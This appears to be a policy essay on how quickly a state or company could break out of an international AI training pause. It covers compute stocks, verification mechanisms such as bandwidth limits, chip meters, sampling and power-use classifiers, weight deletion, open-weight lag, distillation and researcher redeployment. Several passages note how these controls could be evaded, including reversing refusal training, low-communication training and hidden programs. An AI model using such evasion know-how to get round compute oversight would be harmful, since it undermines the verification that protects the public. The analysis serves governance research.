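The leading developers already use much of their computing power for research. About half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025 went to research and development. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's AI lab about a million. The margins of error are wide, and Google's figure could be off by more than half a million in either direction.

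Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research that year and $2.7 billion on inference. The share devoted to research has not obviously fallen since. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

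AI developers spend only a minority of their R&D compute budget on the final training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

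A ban on training would therefore leave OpenAI and Anthropic with hundreds of thousands of chips previously used for research. The companies could use them to serve customers instead, but the training software and the fast network would still be in place.

Many other chips belong to cloud providers or do unrelated work, such as choosing advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google has said that about half of its AI computing served its cloud business, although some of that ran Google's models for business customers.

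Developers can also rent large amounts of computing capacity at short notice. Anthropic's computing bill reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion for capacity under short-term commitments, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). At $3 per chip-hour, $5 billion would rent about 760,000 H100s for three months. Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term capacity than for long-term contracts, but even at $6 per chip-hour, the same amount would rent about 380,000.

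The supply is growing quickly, too. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025.

### How long the run would take

If H100s reach 40% of their top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, 100,000 of them do about 3.5×10^24 FLOP a day. The table applies the same assumptions to other numbers of chips. The second row is roughly half what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The last column is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026.

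| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 2,500 years |
| 870,000 | 48 minutes | 3 days | 17 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 4 years |

These estimates are two and a half times as long as those calculated for the MIRI draft, because Scher and colleagues assumed a faster number format and slightly higher efficiency. Denain and Wu are more pessimistic about efficiency and assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of top speed in ordinary training, which would stretch the 29-day run to between 33 and 77 days. Their figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. Reinforcement learning would be even slower. At 10% of top speed, the same run would take almost four months.

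A bigger fleet can make up for these losses. At 10% of top speed, 870,000 chips would still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. But a dangerous model might need a larger run, and one three times as large would take about six weeks.

### The work around the run

The owner would also need data, people who knew how to manage a large training run, and suitable links between the chips. No one has published good measurements of how long it takes to switch chips to training, so the following example uses invented figures.

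A prepared company and an unprepared chip owner both want to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The company needs three days to move its users elsewhere and load the training software, and breakdowns make its run a fifth longer. The unprepared owner spends three months hiring staff, collecting data and rewiring the site in parallel, then loses half a run's worth of time to a failed first attempt.

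| | 100,000 chips | 870,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared company | 38 days | 7 days |
| Unprepared owner | 133 days | 95 days |

With almost nine times as many chips, the prepared company cuts its time from more than five weeks to one week. The unprepared owner still needs about three months. For anyone with a large fleet, preparation matters more than the number of chips. Preparation is also a form of hedging that inspectors would find hard to prove, since a company can have lawful reasons to keep an experienced team, a clean dataset and tested code.

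Experiments could add much more time. If a 29-day final run used 9.6% of a project's chip time, as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would keep 100,000 chips busy for about ten months. At MiniMax's 22.6%, it would take just over four months. But a developer may have finished its experiments before the agreement began, or may learn from other people's experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to save time in this way. The evidence is inconclusive, since MiniMax's figures fit that idea but Z.ai's do not.

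### What could slow a switch, and what could only reveal it

Inspectors who check a data center's work might catch a secret switch to forbidden training early, which would leave more time to respond. But they could not slow a government that had already expelled them. To slow such a government, the parties would have to change the chips, the links between them or where they are kept.

Most of the technology for either purpose is unfinished. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. They remained hopeful because inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology. Scher later helped write the MIRI draft, which relies heavily on such access.

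### Slower links and specialized chips

Scher and Thiergart considered restricting the links between chips especially promising. A group of, say, 128 chips would keep its fast internal links, but its connection to the outside would be just fast enough for text. At 10 megabytes a second, a terabyte of weight changes would take about 28 hours to leave the group. They thought minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

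Text services would lose little speed, though their owners might have to rewrite some software. Video services and AI agents that watch a screen need higher-bandwidth connections, which would also make training easier.

The main weakness is that researchers are developing training methods that require less frequent communication. One rough extrapolation from a much smaller model suggests that these methods could limit the slowdown to about tenfold, which would still turn a 29-day run into one of nearly ten months. After an open breakout, however, the restriction would last only until technicians reinstalled the fast network.

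Regularly wiping the chips' memory would strengthen the restriction, because each group would lose any training progress it had not yet sent out. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, a wipe that inspectors could verify took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to under an hour, but nobody has shown this at a working data center.

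Chips designed only for inference would be harder to convert to training, since an owner could not add the missing circuits to a finished chip. They would delay a switch even after inspectors had left. Scher and Thiergart list them among the technologies whose development has to start early. They would be one of the most expensive options, because the industry would have to design and manufacture them and the parties would have to retire or lock up their existing general-purpose chips.

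Reinforcement learning limits what such chips could achieve, because they would be good at generating the model's attempts at tasks, and a few ordinary chips could then handle the learning. Hardware is already changing in a way that could help with this. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A meter built into each chip could also count its FLOP and stop the chip at a limit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a design that would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Ansari says meters need more research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. A meter would also have to resist tampering by a state that has the chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of protective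 enclosure for existing chips within two years, but there has been little visible progress since then.

### Checking the work

In a sampling scheme, equipment on the network records what goes into and out of the chips. The verifier picks some of these records at random, re-runs the jobs with the declared model and checks that the results match. If 1% of the records were false, 500 random checks would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^500). A small set of computers could therefore check a large data center.

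The chips would have to produce exactly repeatable results, which they normally do not. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that making them do so slows them by about 5%. It would be harder to provide a computer that both governments trust, which is needed because the verifier's computer could leak users' conversations or the developer's methods. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

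A matching result also shows only that the declared program ran. If that program was generating attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning, the results would still match. The parties would need an agreed list of permitted models and programs, and some way to tell what the output was for.

Cryptographic proofs could one day replace the trusted computer by confirming a result without revealing the weights. In one small experiment, producing such a proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation. Sampling would reduce the time needed, since an owner would have to prove only a tiny fraction of the work, but such proofs are still far from routine use.

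A cheaper approach is to infer what the chips are doing from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in data centers whose owners cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an owner trying to deceive them.

Even if owners were honest, a classifier with 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs were training and the classifier was right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 innocent ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors could use these alarms to decide where to look first, but a government would be reckless to bomb a data center because of one.

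### Checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Under a customer-check rule, they would also verify who the customer is, who owns the company and what it wants the chips for. Ansari rates the use of billing records as possible now and identity checks as possible soon. A 2023 American executive order set a precedent by requiring identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but President Trump's administration revoked it in January 2025.

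Providers could warn a regulator when a customer approached a compute limit, without reading the customer's data. At 40% of top speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A provider might ask questions once a customer had used 350,000 H100-hours. The added cost should be small, although honest customers would have to disclose more about their business.

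The main weakness of these checks is that each provider sees only its own customers' use. Someone who rents from several companies may look like a small customer to each of them unless the providers or their governments share records. The checks also do not cover companies that own their chips, and a provider might not report a secret project run by its own government. The checks are best suited to preventing a private company from breaking out against its government's wishes.

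### Chips in storage

The parties could also take surplus chips out of service. Inspectors would count them, seal them in a warehouse and watch the doors with cameras, much as inspectors monitored the surplus centrifuges Iran stored under the 2015 nuclear deal. The seals and cameras already exist, but no government has tried this with a large stock of AI chips.

The guards and cameras would cost little compared with the idle hardware. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s are about $3 billion of equipment that earns nothing. Owners of newer and faster chips would lose much more.

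The owner could take the chips back, so storage would not permanently reduce latent capability. But to use them, the owner would have to break the seals in view of the cameras, then install and connect the chips. Installing 100,000 chips would take 20 days if technicians could install 5,000 a day, or 100 days at 1,000 a day.

How quickly chips can be reinstalled matters especially for Plan A, which would leave each country with a large stock of stored chips. A country that kept empty, powered buildings next to the warehouse could return those chips to service quickly. Storing the chips and the networking equipment separately, perhaps in different countries, would reduce that advantage.

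## Model weights, published methods and AI that does research

Inspectors can lock chips in a warehouse, but software is much harder to take out of service. A developer that stops training still has its finished models, the methods and data that produced them, and AI systems that can help with further research. These could shorten breakout time by months or years.

### Saved weights and deletion

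A defector that has kept a frontier model can train it further and use it for research. Deleting the weights would prevent both, but only until the developer trained the model again. A developer that kept its code, data and notes would have to repeat the final training run but not the earlier experiments. Repeating a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a month with 100,000 H100-equivalents but nine and a half months with 10,000. Deletion therefore gains little time while chips are plentiful, but much more if the agreement also limits them.

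Inspectors could watch a company wipe the storage it had declared. But as Barnett pointed out, no government could prove to a rival that it had destroyed every copy of a model's weights. Even an honest developer might not know about a copy that an employee or a foreign intelligence service had taken. The United States and China would each have to assume that the other might still have its best models. Deletion would be more effective against a company acting without its government's help, and would leave thieves with fewer copies to steal.

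The September 2026 proposal to delete the strongest models allows for further deletions. If a better training method leaked, the body running the agreement could order the parties to delete the strongest permitted model and use a weaker one. If someone released an open-weight model above the permitted level, deletion would no longer help, and the body would reduce everyone's chips instead.

### The open-weight floor

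Deletion cannot set a defector back further than the best open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 93 days behind the closed frontier, up from 64 days when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

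Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

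None of these directly measures skill at AI research, which matters most for breakout. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) noted that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 matched the best American model at writing fast code for AI chips, which makes experiments cheaper. Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old American model on hard mathematics.

A defector starting from the open-weight model might also need more than 93 days to catch up. Raschka's method measures how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, not how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the backward-looking measure, but scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview almost nine months after that model's April announcement. Moonshot seems to have needed about seven months, since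 in November its K3.1 Pro outscored Anthropic's Fable 5, a model of similar strength to Mythos Preview, on the index Raschka used.

Developers also use their best models before the public hears of them. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from late February, more than eight months before K3.1 Pro's release. A company that deleted such a model would therefore fall back further than the public figures suggest.

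The level of AI capability available to everyone can rise with new releases, but it can't fall. An agreement could stop its members from releasing more models, but those already released would remain available.

### Distillation

Trailing AI developers stay close to the frontier partly through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company might ask a rival's chatbot millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

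Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes from patchy evidence that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several. That is probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill, such as solving mathematics problems.

Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, to smaller models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. At roughly four bytes per token, these collections would occupy 16 and 400 gigabytes. A portable drive could hold enough of a deleted model's answers to pass on many of its skills. An agreement that relied on deleting weights would also have to cover stored outputs, including those saved by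 customers.

A distilled model is usually weaker than the model it learned from, and a small one is much weaker. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a test drawn from a mathematics competition. A distilled model that uses nearly as many weights for each token scored 72.6%, while one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%. Followers must also do their own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

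Distillation becomes less useful once the leading developers stop improving their models, because a student model trained on a teacher's answers cannot get much beyond the teacher's level. If the United States and China froze their strongest models, followers could keep catching up until they reached the frozen level, but would then need original research to go further. A defector trying to build a model stronger than any that exists would have no teacher to copy.

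During a long pause, more companies and countries would still become able to attempt a breakout. The leaders could slow this by withholding their strongest models, but that would sacrifice lawful uses that an agreement is supposed to preserve.

### How fast methods improve

*The Price of Progress* (2025) supports the MIRI draft's figure of threefold a year. It tracked the price of running open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

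More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given test score with the least training. The computing power required fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

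The table shows how long it would take for a capability that now requires 10^26 FLOP to fit under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, if progress continued at each of these rates.

| Improvement per year | Source of the estimate | Time until the capability fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues; *The Price of Progress* | 4.2 years |
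| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's highest result | 1.1 years |

The highest estimates measure how quickly the resources needed to match another developer's achievement fall. Followers know what is possible and can often distill from the leader's models. These rates would probably fall if the leader stopped, and they are a poor guide to how soon a secret program could go beyond the frontier. They are more relevant to a small group trying to rebuild a model that existed before the agreement.

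### Methods that need large computers

A limit on training might also slow the improvement in methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed or replaced improvements in small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to perform equally well. Together with estimates from other research, these experiments accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

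Most of the remaining gain came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and from better balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs grow. Even within the small range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold to 29-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes made up 88% of the gain the researchers could explain at the training scales of 2023.

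A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain is about 1.5-fold a year. At the slower rate, it would take eleven years before the 10^26 FLOP capability in the table could be trained within the limit, which would help an agreement that kept training runs small.

The evidence is limited, however. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from them to runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks account for much of the recent progress. Data would be hard to restrict because a company could lawfully collect examples and write practice tasks for its existing products, then use them in a breakout.

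A defector with a large data center would also benefit from methods whose value depends on scale. A method that did little on a small permitted cluster might become valuable on 100,000 chips. But the defector would need time and chips to find out which methods worked at that scale, since many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

### Public methods that nobody may use

Davidson's objection to Plan A was partly that companies would publish methods even when regulators banned their use. Suppose newly published methods could make chips three times as effective each year, but regulators permit only enough of them for a 1.5-fold annual gain. After five years, all the published methods together could make chips 243 times as effective, while the permitted ones would make them about 8 times as effective. A defector that adopted the banned methods could then make its chips about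 32 times as effective as they were under the rules, without buying any more.

In practice it would probably gain less, because improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, including the transformer, the gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. With a similar overlap, the 32-fold gain in the example would be roughly tenfold, which would still cut a ten-month training run to about a month.

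The defector would also need time to make the new methods work together. Epoch AI's account of how followers copy leaders gives some idea of how long this might take. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Under Plan A the defector would have the full code and experimental results, so it should need less time.

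### AI as research labor

The models that restrained companies keep can also help build the next ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this with access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

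*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A 46% success rate isn't the share of research that AI does, because employees choose which tasks to hand over and probably choose ones they expect to work. Longer projects also need people to catch the failures. If a project consisted of three such tasks in a row and nobody intervened, the agents would complete it about a tenth of the time.

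Evidence from outside the companies was weaker as of the summer. IFP, an American think tank, noted in August 2026 that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, although Anthropic's did. METR's estimate is newer and draws on data that outsiders lack, but it covers only one company and only tasks with clear goals.

If the twofold estimate is right, a breakout that would have taken a year without AI's help could take about six months for a company that kept its models and enough chips to run them. The company could do much of the early work on chips it was lawfully using for inference. Developers could train the permitted models to refuse AI research, but that would not stop a defector with the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse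 such training easily.

### Why the permitted level matters

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) provides a simple model for estimating how much a higher permitted level would shorten breakout time. The model's capability scale, F, runs from 0 (an AI that can take over a developer's programming) to 1 (an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). In the model, research with the same computing power goes ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0, and quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed.

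Without an agreement, the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The first half of the scale then takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Under an agreement that held computing power at its starting level, the whole scale would take about 32 months. Because the speed of research is proportional to 10^F, the time left for a defector starting at level F is:

breakout time = 32 months × (10^(−F) − 0.1) ÷ 0.9

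The table applies this formula to four possible limits. The last column assumes that the parties have let the stock of chips quadruple before the breakout begins.

| Permitted level (F) | Research speed, same chips | Breakout time | Breakout time with four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 months | 16 months |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 8 months | 4 months |
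| 0.75 | 5.6 | 3 months | 6 weeks |

In this model, stopping three-quarters of the way along the scale leaves about a twelfth of the time, compared with a quarter if AI did not speed up research. The model assumes a tenfold increase in research speed, which nobody has measured. With a twofold increase, about a fifth of the time would remain. Epoch AI has also studied limits on how well huge numbers of AI researchers can divide up their work, which might keep the increase small.

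In the model, lowering the permitted level from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles breakout time, as does removing three-quarters of the chips. The time the other parties need depends partly on how quickly capabilities spread to secret programs.

### Whether to publish the research

Inspectors cannot judge any of this without knowing which methods exist. A METR staff member, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, defended Plan A's publication rule, drawing on METR's experience of assessing AI companies.

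METR had to decide in advance what to ask and justify each question by its connection to risk. For example, it could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, but not for a full description of how the company trained it. The companies' lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors. If the research were public, outside scientists could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about, and regulators would not have to foresee every loophole in their rules.

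The author accepts that publication would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and cost the United States much of its lead over China. It would also give every secret program and non-signatory the latest methods. METR's November assessment shows how hard it is to inform outsiders without also helping other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster.

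A critic of Plan A would instead allow only researchers with security clearances to learn about advanced methods, and would make passing them on a serious crime. China and the United States would each have officials working inside the other's laboratories. The critic expects that researchers who communicate freely will eventually discover a method so efficient that limits on large data centers no longer matter.

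Someone replied that under this arrangement both governments would still learn of the discovery, and either could use it in secret. The critic conceded that this would be very dangerous, but thought any delay was worth having. Such secrecy would lengthen breakout time for companies and countries outside the two governments' control, but would do little to restrain the governments themselves, which have the most chips to hide.

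Publishing a more efficient training method would shorten breakout time for almost everyone, but would make it easier to estimate. Suppose a secret program has 10,000 chips and needs nine and a half months for a forbidden run. If a published method makes training ten times more efficient, the program needs only a month, and the other parties can work that out. If the program discovers the method itself and keeps it secret, the others will still think they have nine and a half months. Knowing the shorter time is an advantage, but only if they can respond within a month.

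The METR staff member expects governments to settle for something between these positions, with outside auditors working inside the companies. In METR's first attempt, a single employee spent three weeks inside a company and could not tell even a manager how the work was going.

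## Idled weapons scientists and restrained AI researchers

Even if governments locked up the chips and deleted the weights, the people who trained frontier models would still know how to train them, and many would be looking for other work. Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving tens of thousands of weapons scientists short of money and freer to travel. The United States and its partners spent the next two decades paying many of them to do civilian research. Few seem to have gone to work for hostile governments, but it is hard to show that the payments were the reason.

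### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. According to the Arms Control Association, Western officials feared that impoverished experts would sell their skills, especially to Iran and North Korea. At least one tried to find a foreign buyer. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Soviet bioweapons institute at Obolensk, approached the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

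That year the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and it began funding projects in 1994. A sister organization, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, soon opened in Kyiv. Weapons institutes proposed civilian research, and the centers paid the scientists who did it. By the early 2010s the Moscow center had spent more than $800 million on projects involving over 70,000 people. That averages about $11,000 per person, including equipment.

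In 1994 the US Energy Department started its own program, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paid weapons scientists to work with American laboratories and companies in the hope that the research would lead to permanent private-sector jobs. Congress gave it $28 million in 2007, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). A second program, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, tried to create jobs in the closed cities where Russia built its nuclear weapons. It ended in 2006, after the agreement with Russia that governed it expired.

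Russia needed the money less as its economy recovered. By 2007 a senior official at its atomic energy agency had told American auditors that the Energy Department's program was no longer relevant. President Dmitry Medvedev announced in 2010 that Russia would leave the Moscow center. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* linked this decision to Russian scientists' declining political influence. Russia left in 2015, and the center moved to Kazakhstan.

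### Whether the money made a difference

For the first decade, almost nobody checked whether the programs worked. The PONARS Eurasia policy memo *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* criticized the lack of evidence that they were effective. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber then surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reported that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state.

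Half the scientists had received Western grants. Of these, 12% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 25% of those without grants. Ball concluded that "the programs work", according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a December 2004 lecture.

A gap that large is probably not due to chance, but the grants may not have caused it. Scientists with good Western contacts were more likely to get a grant, and probably had less interest in moving to North Korea anyway. Comparing recipients with rejected applicants, about 12% of the sample, would have been fairer, but the 25% figure combines them with the 38% who never applied. The State Department program that supported the Moscow center also paid for the survey.

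The survey missed many of the people who mattered most, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes. Among the scientists surveyed, those who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing to move than their colleagues. Those with Western grants were less willing to move than those with only Russian ones, which suggests that contact with the West, as well as the income, may have discouraged them from moving.

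The Energy Department said it had supported more than 16,770 scientists, but GAO found that this number included people who had never worked on weapons. Of the 6,453 people in the 97 projects for which GAO found complete payment records, 54% had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out, or about $2,900 each, while those who did claim experience averaged about $5,000.

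Some of the 54% may have had weapons experience and not disclosed it. The Russian and Ukrainian governments disliked scientists being asked about such experience, and some American laboratory officials believed that Russian law forbade them to ask. But 15% of the people paid were born in 1970 or later, too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit or keep younger scientists. The program was meant to keep existing weapons skills from spreading, but it may also have helped weapons institutes train new people.

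The department's count of new jobs was also unreliable. The department credited one institute with 350 jobs, but the institute's officials knew of only 160, most of them part-time.

Arnaudo reported in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some of the institutes that received the money also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran, and that some members of Congress asked whether the United States was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear program. The Moscow center's director, Adriaan van der Meer, defended the center in a Lincoln Daily News story (2011), saying it had created a civilian research community almost from scratch in a country where 85% of scientists had worked in military laboratories.

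Few weapons scientists seem to have gone to the countries that worried Western officials. According to a Pentagon official cited in *Issues in Science and Technology*, about 300 scientists left the Soviet bioweapons agency for the United States, Europe and elsewhere. The article adds that nobody knew how many had moved to countries of concern. Two people interviewed for the National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) knew of about half a dozen colleagues who had traveled to Iran.

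The programs may deserve some credit for this, but there was also less demand for foreign scientists than Western officials had feared. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, notes that the expected exodus never happened even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were all working on nuclear weapons. Governments that want a bomb almost always rely on their own citizens, and often send them abroad for training first. While Western officials watched for Russians leaving, Russia was teaching hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, a practice Parrish and Robinson (2000) called "brain drain through training".

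### Iraq, Libya and the Khan network

After invading Iraq in 2003, the United States tried job programs again, but started late. The occupation authorities dissolved the Iraqi armed forces in May, but the State Department did not announce a program for weapons scientists until December. By then American forces had detained several of the best-known scientists, including Amir al-Saadi, who had surrendered in April, and others had good reason to stay hidden.

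The Energy Department extended its own program to Iraq and Libya in 2004. GAO found that 97% of the money the department spent on Libyan projects through May 2007 went to management and oversight at American laboratories.

An offer of work would have made no difference to Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist responsible for the worst known leak of nuclear skill. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that was helping to develop centrifuges, and he took the designs home to Pakistan. He ran Pakistan's enrichment program and then, with a network of suppliers in several countries, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan treated him as a national hero, and he had money, prestige and a large laboratory. Better security at the Dutch company might have prevented the theft, and closer attention to the suppliers might have ended the sales sooner.

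Paying AI researchers would likewise help only with those who might return to forbidden work because they needed the income. It would not stop someone who thought the agreement was wrong, or who wanted their own country to win.

Libya bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design but never got close to a bomb. This would not surprise sociologists who study technology.

### Skill that nobody writes down

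Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to convey in written instructions, such as how to ride a bicycle, and is best learned beside someone who already has it. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that building nuclear weapons depends on such knowledge. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skill would be lost when they died. A later government would then have to reinvent the bomb to some extent, instead of just copying it.

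They based this partly on history. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer at first thought that about three experienced theorists, and perhaps as many younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems of an atomic bomb. MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines* that within three years Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because the engineering was much harder than the physicists expected. The Soviet bomb project had a detailed description of the American design from a spy, Klaus Fuchs, and Stalin gave it top priority. The Soviets still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Part of that time went into producing plutonium, but Soviet engineers also had to repeat most of the calculations and experiments.

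Scientists had trouble designing weapons even when they could read their colleagues' files. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its staff could read what Los Alamos had written, but few had designed a weapon and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first two tests failed, one with an explosion so weak that it left the test tower standing. They failed partly because the designers had chosen to try something new.

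American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi in the late 1980s that a new colleague took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One estimated that the country had about fifty good designers, down from a peak of around eighty in 1976. Another had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook and found it impossible.

Small omissions can matter a great deal. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information about centrifuges, but many of their machines broke apart. Carrigan explains that the technicians were assembling them without fabric gloves, and traces of sweat and skin could unbalance a rotor. The engineers probably took weeks to work this out.

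Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who spent two years in Kazakhstan studying the former Soviet bioweapons program, found that such skill belongs to teams and places as well as to individuals. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), she argues that collecting the right information and experts does not guarantee a working weapon. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses examples from a later book on the same subject. Both the United States and the Soviet Union suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved bioweapons work between sites or teams. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the same trouble on a smaller scale when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

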